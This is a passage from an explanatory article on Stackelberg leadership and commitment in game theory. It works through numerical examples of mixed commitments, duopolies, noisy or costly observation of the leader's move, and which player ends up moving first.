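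Without symmetry, a player's payoff from following can fall between its payoffs from simultaneous play and from leading. Amir and Stepanova show in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly* that in price competition, a firm with a large enough cost advantage would rather lead than follow. Suppose one seller in the price market above still has no production costs, but its rival now pays 8 per unit. The low-cost seller earns 51.34 under simultaneous play, 51.44 as the follower and 51.57 as the leader.

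The differences are small. The low-cost seller benefits when its rival charges more, and the rival charges 8.27 under simultaneous play, 8.29 if it leads and 8.36 if it follows. The rival sells so little that it would gain little from getting the low-cost seller to charge more, so it barely raises its own price when it leads. The low-cost seller sells far more, and does better by leading than by following.

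Private information can also favour the follower, even when the players choose outputs and moving first would normally help. In *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987), the leader knows something about demand that the follower does not, and the leader's output reveals it. A large output suggests strong demand, which encourages the follower to produce more. In the straight-line market, the follower's best reply is (a − x₁)/2, where a is the highest price it thinks any buyer would pay and x₁ is the leader's output. If each extra unit from the leader raised the follower's estimate of a by 1, the follower would not cut back at all.

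The leader therefore produces less to make demand look weak. In equilibrium, the follower allows for this motive and still works out what the leader knows. The leader loses profit by holding down its output anyway, and Gal-Or finds a wide range of cases in which the follower ends up better off.

### When the leader has nothing safe to commit to

In all of these markets, the leader could at least choose the same action as in simultaneous play. Matching pennies gives it no such action because the game has no pure equilibrium. Each player shows heads or tails, and the leader wins 1 from the follower if the two match and loses 1 if they differ, so one player always wants to switch. A leader that has to show its coin first always loses, because the follower shows the opposite side.

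In this game, when the players move simultaneously, each uses a mixed strategy in equilibrium, which means choosing probabilities over actions. Each shows heads half the time, and both break even on average. Moving first with a pure action therefore lowers the leader's payoff from 0 to −1.

The leader can avoid this loss if it can commit to the probabilities rather than to an action. The follower then knows that the leader will toss a fair coin, but not how it will land, and both break even again. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) explains when this is realistic. Randomizing is useless if the follower sees the leader's actual action before choosing. It can work if the follower knows how often the leader takes each action over the long run, but not which one it is taking this time. For example, regular train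 passengers learn how often ticket inspectors board without knowing whether one will board today.

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, recall that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern explained the value of such games by imagining two versions, one in which the first player announces a mixed strategy and one in which the second does. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player gets the same payoff in both versions. Committing to its best mixed strategy therefore neither helps nor hurts the leader in a two-player zero-sum game.

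### Committing to probabilities

In other games, a mixed commitment can be worth more than any pure one. Consider this game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Row plays Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Row earns 1 more from Up than from Down, whatever Column does. If both move at once, Row therefore chooses Up, Column chooses Left, and Row earns 2. If Row can commit to Down, Column switches to Right and Row earns 3. Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) treats the ability to commit to a distribution over actions as an even stronger advantage. In this game, Right is attractive to Column as long as Row plays Down at least half the time, so Row can earn more by playing Up the rest of the time.

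| Row's probability of Up | Column's best reply | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | Left | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | tie, Column picks Left | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | tie, Column picks Right | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | Right | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | Right | 3 | 1 |

The usual way to find the best mixed commitment is to take the follower's actions one at a time, find the probabilities that pay the leader most while keeping that action a best reply, and then compare the results. Left is a best reply for Column if Row plays Up at least half the time, and the most Row can earn this way is 2. Right is a best reply if Row plays Up at most half the time, and the most Row can earn this way is 3.5. Row therefore commits to an even mix of Up and Down. Column then earns 0.5, compared with 1 under either simultaneous play or a pure commitment to Down.

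Row earns 3.5 only if Column chooses Right when it is indifferent. If Column chose Left, Row would earn 1.5. Theorists call the solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if they assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and a weak one if they assume the opposite. Row can avoid relying on either assumption by playing Up with a probability of 0.49, which makes Right strictly better for Column and still earns Row 3.49. The same method works for the harmful tie between Left and Right in the earlier game. A tiny probability of Bottom makes Left strictly better for the follower, and the leader then earns just under 2.

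But the leader has to know where the tie is. Suppose that Left pays Column 1.1 when Row plays Up. Column now prefers Left whenever the probability of Up is above about 0.476, so a leader who chose 0.49 would earn less than half of what it expected. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that this fragility is normal. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's come from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is unique, and is either pure or mixed and unstable, meaning that a small deviation in the follower's response can spoil it. A cautious leader can stay further from the tie. Playing Up with probability 0.4 earns Row only 0.1 less than the ideal and leaves room for a fair amount of error.

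Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that, except in games with certain ties, if a leader with a finite list of actions has a pure action that is the best of all commitments, mixed ones included, then that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise the leader would have a better action against that reply, and could earn more by moving a little probability to it. The follower would not change its reply, because it strictly preferred it. So when a leader can earn more by committing than in any Nash equilibrium, its best commitment is mixed.

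In the duopoly with outputs of 3, 4 and 6, seller A's best pure commitment is 6, but once B replies with 3, A would rather produce 4. Suppose A instead commits to producing 4 or 6 with equal chances. B now earns 12 on average from producing either 3 or 4. If it produces 3, A averages 19 instead of 18. A gains this extra unit of profit only because B has just three outputs to choose from. If B could choose any output, it would reply to A's average of 5 with 3.5, and A would average 16.5, less than the 17.5 it would get by committing to 5 for certain.

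Mixing also changes the outcome of the Traveler's Dilemma, where a pure claim of 100 earned the leader 97 and the follower 101. Leonardos and Melolidakis calculate that when the leader commits to the best mixed strategy, the two players earn the same amount, and the result is very close to the best they could achieve together.

### Why mixing is safe against a single follower

A leader who commits to a pure strategy can do worse than in simultaneous play, as in matching pennies. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that a leader who commits to a mixed strategy in a finite two-player game can get at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium, although ties complicate the result.

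As with pure actions, the proof starts from the fact that the leader can commit to its own equilibrium strategy, which is now mixed. The follower will often have several best replies, because in a mixed equilibrium it is indifferent among all the actions it uses. The leader's equilibrium payoff is an average over those actions, so at least one of them gives the leader that average or more. The leader can normally make this action the follower's only best reply by adjusting its own probabilities very slightly. In a 2004 report, von Stengel and Zamir called such a reply inducible.

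If two of the follower's actions pay the follower the same amount whatever the leader does, the leader cannot break the tie. The leader's equilibrium payoffs then form a range instead of a single number. The top of the range is at least as high as any of the leader's Nash payoffs, but the leader may end up lower in the range if the follower breaks the tie against the leader.

The guarantee extends to correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everybody knows and tells each player only their own part. Each player then finds that following the recommendation is a best reply, given what it reveals about the others. Take two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge, with the leader's payoff first:

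| | Follower goes | Follower waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader goes** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Leader waits** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Suppose the mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, with equal probability. A driver told to go knows that the other will wait, so going pays 7 and waiting pays 6. A driver told to wait thinks the other is equally likely to go or wait, so waiting pays 4 on average and going pays 3.5. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5, more than in the game's symmetric mixed equilibrium.

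The leader can do at least as well without a mediator. Sort the mediator's draws by what the follower hears. When the follower hears "go", the leader always waits and earns 2. When the follower hears "wait", the leader goes half the time and earns 6.5 on average. The payoff of 5 is a weighted average of these two numbers, so the better of them must be at least 5. The leader therefore commits to going half the time. The follower has exactly the same reason to wait as if the mediator had told it to, and the leader earns 6.5. (Here the leader can do better still by committing to go, which earns 7.)

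The same reasoning applies to any correlated equilibrium of a two-player game, because it requires only that the follower be willing to obey the mediator. The leader's willingness to obey no longer matters once the leader has committed. Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, use this to give an easy proof of von Stengel and Zamir's result by merging the separate calculations for each of the follower's actions into one.

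### Two followers can undo the guarantee

Von Stengel and Zamir find that most of these conclusions fail with three or more players. In one example, players A, B and C each choose heads or tails. B and C win 4 each if both choose the side that A did not. Otherwise A wins 4 and they get nothing.

Under simultaneous play, B and C need to choose the same side, but if A could predict which, it would choose that side too and win. In one equilibrium, all three toss fair coins. B and C then both end up opposite A a quarter of the time, so A earns 3 on average. No equilibrium gives A less, because when B and C choose independently, A's best reply earns at least 3 on average.

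Now let A lead by committing to toss a fair coin. B and C no longer need to be unpredictable, since A cannot exploit a pattern. They can both choose heads, and they win whenever A's coin lands on tails. Neither gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium between them. A's payoff drops from 3 to 2. A would do worse with any other probabilities, because B and C would both choose the side that A is less likely to show.

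This outcome is not certain. B and C can also keep tossing their coins independently, which is another equilibrium between them and still gives A 3. But both prefer the equilibrium in which they coordinate, and A cannot rule it out. A single follower chooses its best reply, and the leader can settle any tie with a small adjustment. Two followers must respond to each other as well as to the leader, and their game can have several equilibria that no small adjustment removes. If one player controlled both B's coin and C's, A would earn 2 even under simultaneous play and would lose nothing by leading. A coalition that leads several independent outsiders faces the same difficulty.

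The leader would be in a stronger position if it could also act as the mediator. Conitzer and Korzhyk extend their calculation to three or more players by letting the leader commit to a correlated strategy, in which it randomly draws an action for every player and privately recommends to each follower what to do. Such a leader could commit to any correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. But besides moving first, it needs a private channel to each follower, and the followers have to follow its recommendations.

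### How a weak leader can gain a lot

Most of the leaders' gains so far have been modest. The Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide limited budgets among several battlefields, allows much larger ones. In the lottery version, each player receives a share of every battlefield's value equal to its share of the total spending there. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two fields, called North and South here. North is worth 1 to each player. South is worth 5 to the leader but only 0.5 to the follower. The follower's budget is 1.

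| | Leader's spending, North / South | Follower's spending, North / South | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader's budget 0.5, simultaneous play** | 0.025 / 0.475 | 0.340 / 0.660 | 2.161 | 1.223 |
| **Leader's budget 0.5, leader first** | 0.136 / 0.364 | 0.559 / 0.441 | 2.458 | 1.079 |
| **Leader's budget 2, simultaneous play** | 0.667 / 1.333 | 0.833 / 0.167 | 4.889 | 0.611 |
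| **Leader's budget 2, leader first** | 0.543 / 1.457 | 0.847 / 0.153 | 4.915 | 0.657 |

The poorer leader spends over five times as much on North as it would under simultaneous play, although it cares far more about South. The follower moves money north to defend its share, which makes South easier for the leader to win. The leader's payoff rises by 14 per cent and the follower's falls. The richer leader instead spends less on North than it would under simultaneous play. The follower takes advantage, and both end up better off.

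The poorer leader's spending on North draws more spending from the follower, as with complements, yet the follower loses. In the price market, each seller benefits when the other charges more. On North, the leader's spending hurts the follower, but the follower's spending helps the leader by keeping money away from South. The rule that complements favour the follower therefore does not apply when players' interests differ in this way.

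Leading makes no difference if the two players value the fields in the same proportions. The game is then zero-sum in all but scale, since one player can gain only if the other loses. Liu and colleagues show that the leader gains nothing in only one other case, when the players' relative valuations take exactly two values across the fields and the ratio of their budgets equals a particular threshold.

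They also derive an upper limit on the gain. Under simultaneous play, a player can always divide its budget in the same proportions as its opponent and so win the same share of every field. A player with half of the combined budget is therefore guaranteed at least half of the total value, and leading can at most double its payoff. A player with one hundredth of the combined budget might multiply its payoff by up to 100. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gain has no limit for very weak leaders. In the extreme case they use to illustrate this, leading raises the payoff by a few per cent at most, but other examples support the conclusion.

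Suppose the leader has a budget of 1 and cares only about South, which is worth 1 to it. The follower has a budget of 100 and values South at 1 and North at 10,000. Under simultaneous play, the leader puts everything into South. The follower wins North by spending almost nothing there and puts nearly all of its 100 into South, which leaves the leader with a payoff of 1/101, or about 0.01. If the leader moves first and puts half of its budget into North, the follower has to defend North. Its best reply is to spend 99.5 there and only 0.5 on South, so the leader wins half of South's value and its payoff rises to 0.5, about fifty times as much. With a follower's budget of n and a value of n² on North, the same move multiplies the leader's payoff by (n + 1)/2, which grows without limit as n increases.

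The half of its money that the leader puts on North wins nothing it cares about. The leader would move that money to South as soon as the follower had allocated its budget, and if the follower suspected that the leader could do this, it would defend North less heavily.

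## Checking that the commitment is binding and seen

To gain from leading the duopoly, A must make an irreversible commitment and communicate it reliably to its rival. Thomas Schelling set out these two conditions in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he applied the idea of commitment to wars and bargaining, and Huck and Müller (1998) summarize them in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*.

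### What it must cost to back out

Once B has replied to A's 6 units with 3, A could raise its profit from 18 to 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5. If B knows that A is free to do this, both sellers end up producing 4, and A loses the entire profit gain of 2 from moving first.

Schelling's remedies either remove the option of backing out or penalize it. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat. A seller that has signed contracts to deliver 6 units can still deliver fewer, but has to pay damages.

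The penalty needed to hold A to its 6 units depends on when A must decide whether to back out. Suppose A decides at the same moment that B chooses its output. If B expects A to stay at 6, B produces 3, and A would gain 2.25 by cutting to 4.5. If B expects A to back down, B produces 4, and A would gain 4 by cutting to 4. A penalty above 4 therefore holds A to its 6 units whatever B expects, while a penalty below 2.25 never does. If the penalty is between 2.25 and 4, A stays at 6 when B expects it to and backs down when B expects that.

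If A can wait to see B's output, it needs a much larger penalty. B can then produce 6, which leaves A with nothing unless it cuts its own output to 3 and earns 9. If the penalty is below 9, A makes the cut and B earns 18.

A leader that faces only a weak penalty for breaking its commitment can still gain by committing to a smaller output. With a penalty of 1 and simultaneous decisions, A can hold itself to any output below 5. If it chooses an output just below 5, it earns almost 17.5 and gets about three quarters of the full gain from leading.

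### Paying for capacity in advance

Michael Spence in 1977 and Avinash Dixit in 1980 studied an established firm that builds capacity before a possible competitor decides whether to enter. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) describes the firm in both models as committing by paying part of its production costs in advance. The firm can still leave the plant idle, but it ignores money already spent on capacity when deciding how much to produce, so it wants to produce more than it otherwise would.

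Suppose the price is 15 minus total output and each unit costs 3. Outputs and profits are the same as before, because the highest price any buyer would pay is still 12 above cost. Some of the 3 pays for capacity, which A builds first and cannot resell. Both sellers then choose their outputs simultaneously, and B pays the full 3 for each unit.

| Part of A's unit cost paid in advance | Largest output A will want to produce | B's output | A's profit |
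|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 4.67 | 3.67 | 17.11 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 3.33 | 17.78 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 |

A gets the full gain only if running the plant costs nothing, but it gets more than half of the gain by paying a third of the cost in advance. Only the part of the advance payment that A cannot recover commits it. If A could resell unused capacity for 2 a unit, a plant that cost 3 a unit would commit A no more than one that cost 1 a unit with no resale value.

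Building a bigger plant does not help A. Even if it pays the full cost of 8 units in advance, it still wants to produce only 6, and B still produces 3. In Spence's model, idle capacity can deter entry because the entrant expects the firm to use the whole plant after entry. Dixit instead used backward induction, which rules out empty threats. He worked out what the firm would want to produce after entry and found that it would not build capacity only to leave it idle.

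A's commitment must also set a minimum output, because A will be tempted to cut back. *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?* (Hildenbrand, 2010) describes a 1987 model by Garth Saloner in which early output serves as this minimum, since firms can add to it later but cannot take any of it back. Bizzotto and colleagues mention a fishing company whose rivals can count the boats it sends out. The boats set a maximum catch but no minimum. A maximum does not help a leader that wants to commit to producing more than it would in simultaneous play, but it can help one that wants to commit to producing less, as when catches are strategic complements.

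### If the follower may misread the move

A binding choice influences the follower only if the follower learns of it. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) takes the following game from Bagwell. S is the Stackelberg action, C is the Cournot action, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
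| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader earns 1 more from C than from S, whatever the follower does. If both move at the same time, the follower therefore expects C and plays C too, and the leader earns 4. If the follower can see the leader's move before choosing, the follower does best by copying it, so the leader plays S and earns 5.

Now suppose that the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The leader can no longer always play S in equilibrium. Players in a Nash equilibrium know each other's strategies, so the follower would treat any report of C as an error and play S anyway. But then the leader could switch to C and earn 6. If the leader always plays C, the follower treats any report of S as an error, so the leader has no reason to play S.

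Playing C is therefore the leader's only pure equilibrium strategy, and it earns 4. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that noise, however slight, eliminates the first mover's advantage. His proof covers games in which the follower has a single best reply to each action.

The proof requires that any report can follow any action, as Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) point out in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*. This condition fails if B measures A's output in the duopoly with an error that never exceeds 0.1. A reading of 4.5 then proves that A did not produce 6, so B can respond to the reading.

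A follower that sometimes sees nothing is also less of a problem than one that may misread the leader's move. Suppose the follower in the table sees the move with probability p and otherwise gets no report. If it assumes S when it gets no report, the leader earns 5 from S and 6 − 2p from C, so always playing S is an equilibrium when p is at least one half. The leader can keep its full advantage in pure strategies even with a 40 per cent chance of going unseen, but it cannot do so with even a 1 per cent chance of being misread. This is because a follower that reads C cannot tell a real C from an error, whereas it always knows when it has received no report.

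In the duopoly, the leader's gain rises smoothly with p, the chance that its move is seen. The leader, A, produces 12/(3 − p), which is 4 when p is 0 and 6 when p is 1. When p is 0.5, A produces 4.8 and earns 17.28.

### An equilibrium in which the leader keeps almost everything

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on restricting attention to pure strategies. They proved that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

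With a 1 per cent error, the leader in this equilibrium plays S with probability 0.99. On average, 10,000 plays of the game would produce these reports:

| | Report of S | Report of C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 9,801 | 99 |
| **Leader plays C** | 1 | 99 |

A report of S is almost certainly true, so the follower plays S. A report of C is as likely to be false as true, which makes the follower indifferent between S and C. It can therefore mix, and after that report it plays S with a probability of about 0.49.

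This probability makes the leader indifferent between S and C too. If it plays S, the follower plays S about 99.5 per cent of the time, and the leader earns 3 + 2 × 0.995 = 4.99. If it plays C, the follower plays S about 49.5 per cent of the time, and the leader earns 4 + 2 × 0.495 = 4.99. Neither player can do better by changing its strategy, and the leader loses only 0.01 of its gain of 1.

If the report is wrong with probability ε, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε, and the follower plays S after a report of C with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε). The leader then earns 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 4.875 when ε is 10 per cent and 4.5 when it is 25 per cent. Turocy calculates that this equilibrium exists only if the report is at least 75 per cent accurate. Below that accuracy, switching from S to C changes the follower's behaviour too little to offset the extra 1 that the leader earns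 from C.

So the advantage can survive, but it is not guaranteed. With a 1 per cent error, the game has two other equilibria: Bagwell's, which gives the leader 4, and a mixed one in which the leader rarely plays S and earns about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the equilibrium that gives the leader 4.99. But Jörg Oechssler and Karl Schlag found in 2000 that most of the learning and evolutionary processes they studied led to the Cournot outcome. Laboratory subjects in Huck and Müller's experiment moved towards the Stackelberg outcome.

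The equilibrium worth 4.99 is also fragile, because the leader has not committed to its probabilities and has no positive reason to choose exactly 0.99. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found that no such equilibrium comes close to the Stackelberg outcome when the leader must buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price. Mixing is hard to sustain there because the supplier can win over an indifferent buyer with a tiny discount.

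The reassurance is weaker with more players. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) proved in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, in all but exceptional games, small noise approximately preserves at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game. But when several followers could settle on different outcomes, the preserved outcome may not be the one the leader wants.

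### Doubts about the leader make reports believable

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer trace Bagwell's result to the follower's certainty about what the leader will do. Such a follower ignores any report of the leader's move, so the leader gains nothing by trying to influence the report. They argue that followers in real markets always have some doubt about a leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs.

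In the game above, a little doubt about the leader's motives is enough to make an ordinary leader play S without mixing. Suppose that one leader in twenty has private reasons to play C whatever happens, and that the rest play S. If 1 per cent of reports are wrong, 10,000 plays produce 495 true reports of C and 95 false ones, so the follower believes a report of C and responds with C. An ordinary leader then earns 4.98 from S and 4.02 from C, so it plays S.

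Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, studied leaders with private information, such as their own costs, that does not directly affect the follower. When the noise is small, every equilibrium outcome in his model is close to the Stackelberg outcome, except possibly where different types of leader all choose the same action. This exception also applies to the example, because if all leaders play C, the follower dismisses a report of S as an error, so ordinary leaders have no reason to play S.

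Accidental slips remove this exception. Suppose every leader slips 2 per cent of the time, playing the action it did not intend. If leaders aim for C, 10,000 plays produce 198 true reports of S and 98 false ones, so the follower believes a report of S and plays S. If leaders aim for S, the follower believes a report of C for the same reason. Because the follower trusts every report, the leader does best by always aiming for S, which earns it about 4.96. The result depends on whether a surprising action by the leader is more likely than an error in the report.

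This makes Bagwell's result less worrying for most applications. It remains a serious problem where the follower knows the leader's business very well but has poor information about the leader's latest move.

### If the follower has to pay to look

Vardy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, analysed the case where the follower can see the leader's move perfectly, but only at a cost. The leader again loses its advantage in every pure equilibrium, however small the cost. A follower that already knows the leader's strategy will not pay to confirm it, and the leader, knowing that the follower will not look, plays C.

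Here too, a mixed equilibrium preserves the leader's advantage. Suppose looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01 in the game above. The leader plays S with probability 0.99. A follower that does not look plays S, and loses 1 in the 1 per cent of cases where the leader has played C. Its expected loss is also 0.01, so it is indifferent between looking and not looking, and it looks half the time. The leader then earns 5 from S and an average of 5 from C (4 when the follower looks and 6 when it does not), so it keeps its entire gain from moving first.

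This solution is not available in the ordinary quantity duopoly. Whatever the chance that B looks, A's expected profit rises with its output to a single peak and then falls, so A has one best output and no reason to randomise. B can work out that output, so it will not pay to see it, and both sellers produce 4. Morgan and Vardy (2013) show that the same happens in many standard games, including price competition with differentiated products. They also find that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational and sometimes choose inferior actions.

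Private information can again give B a reason to look. B's profit falls by the square of any error in its output, and its best output changes by half a unit for each unit change in A's, so looking is worth a quarter of the variance of A's output. If A's output typically varies by 0.5 around its average because of costs that B cannot see, B would pay up to about 0.06 to look. That is small compared with B's profit of 9 as a follower, but checking a rival's published output may cost even less.

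In contests, where players spend effort to win a prize, the leader's advantage also depends on what the follower can observe. Morgan and Vardy, in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, find that the leader loses its whole advantage if the follower has to pay to see the leader's effort. The advantage survives a small cost if the follower instead sees how effective that effort was, because effectiveness depends partly on luck and the follower cannot deduce it from the leader's strategy.

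Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower choose how precise a signal of the leader's move to buy. The contest then has a mixed equilibrium in which a leader that is the favourite earns even more than with free and perfect observation. However, Pelosse assumes that false signals follow the same probabilities as the leader's mixed strategy, which is convenient but does not obviously hold in lawsuits or election campaigns.

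### Commitments that leave some room

Many leaders can rule out some actions without committing to a single one. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024) give the leader a menu of sets of actions. The leader publicly picks one set, and then both players choose their actions simultaneously, with the leader choosing from that set. This is full leadership if every set contains a single action, and simultaneous play if the only set contains all actions.

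Their main result covers menus that divide the leader's actions into non-overlapping intervals. With such a menu, the leader earns at least its lowest payoff from simultaneous play and at most its payoff from full leadership. Suppose A can commit either to producing less than 5 or to producing 5 or more. If A picks the lower interval, both sellers produce 4 and A earns 16. If A picks the upper interval, it produces 5, though it would like to produce less. B then produces 3.5 and A earns 17.5. A single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a large machine, can therefore secure most of the gain from leading.

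Buyers may prefer such a coarse commitment to full leadership. If the dividing line is just under 8, A still slightly prefers the upper interval and produces about 8. B produces about 2, and the price falls to 2. The combined surplus of buyers and sellers rises to about 70, compared with 67.5 when A can commit to any output.

A leader can do worse than in simultaneous play if one of the commitments available to it allows low and high quantities but none in between. Bizzotto and colleagues give an example with two firms whose unit costs fall as they produce more. The leader can keep its old equipment and produce at most 1/8, buy new equipment and produce between 1/8 and 1/3, or outsource and produce more than 1/3. The follower can see whether the leader has bought the equipment, but cannot tell keeping the old equipment from outsourcing, so not buying commits the leader only to producing either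 at most 1/8 or more than 1/3.

If the leader does not buy the equipment, the follower may suspect that it is keeping its old equipment, and respond with an output of about 0.73. Against so much output, the leader does slightly better by producing 1/8 than by outsourcing, so the suspicion is correct and the leader earns only 0.024. It therefore buys the equipment, produces 1/3 and earns 0.081, which is less than the 0.124 it would earn under simultaneous play or the 0.4 it would earn with full leadership. Another equilibrium of the same game gives it 0.124, but the leader cannot choose which equilibrium the follower expects.

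Overlapping options can cause similar trouble. In another of their examples, two firms want to locate near each other on a line from 0 to 1, and the leader can promise only to stay out of one end or the other. Both promises allow it to locate at the midpoint, where it could earn 0.5. But if the leader promises to stay at or below 0.7 and the follower expects it to go as far as 0.7, the follower locates at 0.9. The leader's best response is then to locate at 0.7, where it earns 0.4. The other promise is no better if the follower expects the mirror image, with the leader at 0.3.

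No menu can do this to A in the ordinary quantity duopoly. Suppose B suspects that A will produce 2, and so produces 5. A then earns 10 by producing 2 but 12 by producing 4. If A has picked a set that contains 4, it will not produce 2, so B's suspicion cannot be correct. The same reasoning rules out every suspicion except 4, so A can always get 16 by picking a set that contains 4.

The difference is how strongly the firms respond to each other. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, a menu that hurts the leader exists whenever the product of the slopes of the two best-reply lines exceeds one half. The product is one quarter in the ordinary duopoly and about 0.69 in the example with falling costs. If the menu also includes the option of making no commitment, the leader can secure at least its lowest payoff from simultaneous play.

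The same results apply if A fixes its output completely but B learns only which set contains it, provided B assumes A has chosen sensibly within that set. If B learns only whether A has produced at least 5, A produces 5 and earns 17.5. A vague report that is always true can therefore preserve more of the leader's advantage than a precise one that is occasionally wrong.

*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) addresses leaders whose actions are partly visible and partly hidden. It starts from security games, in which a defender commits to a mixed strategy because attackers can watch its patrols over time. A railway can likewise commit to how often its uniformed inspectors board, but passengers never learn how often its plain-clothes inspectors do, so that part of the game is still simultaneous.

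## Who gets to lead

So far we have chosen which player leads. Stackelberg expected two sellers to fight over the lead, and to see whether he was right, we need to make the order of moves part of the game. *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games* (Hamilton and Slutsky 1988; final version 1990) does this in two ways. In both versions, each player acts in one of two periods, and a player that waits sees any action the other took in the first period.

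In the *announcement game*, the players announce "early" or "late" and choose their outputs or prices only after hearing each other's announcement. In the *commitment game*, moving early means committing to an output or price on the spot, without knowing whether the other player is waiting. (Economists call these games "observable delay" and "action commitment".)

### Announcing a period first

The announcements form a small game of their own. In the quantity duopoly, sellers that announce the same period earn their profits from simultaneous play, and otherwise one leads and the other follows. A's profit comes first:

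| | B announces early | B announces late |
|---|---|---|
| **A announces early** | 16, 16 | 18, 9 |
| **A announces late** | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

Announcing "early" is better for A whatever B does. If B also announces "early", A gets 16 instead of 9, and if B doesn't, A gets 18 instead of 16. The same is true for B, so both announce "early" and move simultaneously, and neither leads. Each would like to lead, but neither can make the other follow, because a seller can avoid following by announcing "early".

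*Stackelberg versus Cournot equilibrium* (1999) derives conditions on demand and costs for quantity duopolies in general. It largely confirms that simultaneous play is the usual result, although a leader emerges under more restrictive conditions. In the laboratory study *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (Fonseca, Müller and Normann, 2005), many subjects still chose the later period.

The price market gives a different result. With the two identical sellers from before, the profits are:

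| | B announces early | B announces late |
|---|---|---|
| **A announces early** | 32, 32 | 32.14, 33.15 |
| **A announces late** | 33.15, 32.14 | 32, 32 |

A now wants to be late if B is early, and early if B is late. In each of the two pure equilibria, one seller leads and the other follows. Both sellers prefer either outcome to simultaneous play, but each wants the other to lead. If they cannot settle this, they may end up in the mixed equilibrium, where each announces "early" only 11 per cent of the time and they set prices simultaneously about 80 per cent of the time.

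A leader emerges from the announcement game only if at least one player would rather follow than play simultaneously. In *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*, Hoffmann and Rota-Graziosi (2010) derive a rule from this for games in which the players' actions either help each other or hurt each other. If the actions are substitutes for both players at the simultaneous equilibrium, both move early. If they are complements for both, one leads and the other follows, but the rule does not determine which. If they are substitutes for one player and complements for the other, the former leads.

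The rule reverses if one player benefits from more of the other's action while the other is harmed by more of the first player's, so the slopes of the best-reply lines alone do not predict the order of moves. Amir (1995), in *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games*, showed by counterexample that each player's payoff must also change in only one direction as the other's action increases.

### Committing without knowing whether the rival waits

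In the commitment game, the follower can no longer refuse. If A commits to 6 units in the first period, B earns 9 by waiting. B would not earn more by moving early, since A would still produce 6. A is also doing the best it can against a seller that waits. It is therefore an equilibrium for either seller to lead and the other to follow.

In the only other pure equilibrium, both sellers commit to 4 in the first period. But committing to 4 is weakly dominated by waiting, which never earns less and sometimes earns more. If the rival waits or commits to 4, A earns 16 either way. If the rival commits to 6, A earns 9 by waiting and 8 by committing to 4. If the rival commits to 3, A earns 20.25 by waiting and 20 by committing to 4. Waiting is therefore safer than committing to 4 for a seller with any doubt about its rival's output. The sellers can't both wait in equilibrium, though, because either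 could then earn 18 by committing to 6.

Hamilton and Slutsky therefore regarded the two leader-follower outcomes as more plausible than simultaneous play. A small cost of moving early, such as storage, seems to strengthen their case. If both sellers planned to commit to 4, each could save that cost by waiting and producing 4 later, so this equilibrium disappears.

However, Matsumura, Murooka and Ogawa (2009), in *Randomized Strategy Equilibrium and Simultaneous-Move Outcome in the Action Commitment Game*, found a mixed equilibrium that takes its place. If moving early costs 0.01 in the quantity example, each seller commits to about 4.12 units with probability 0.84 and otherwise waits. As the cost approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 and the output approaches 4. The result is then practically the same as under simultaneous play, so the simultaneous outcome is less fragile than the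 argument from dominated strategies suggests. The mixed equilibrium is also the only one that treats the two identical sellers alike, which matters if nothing determines which of them should lead.

### The seller with less to fear

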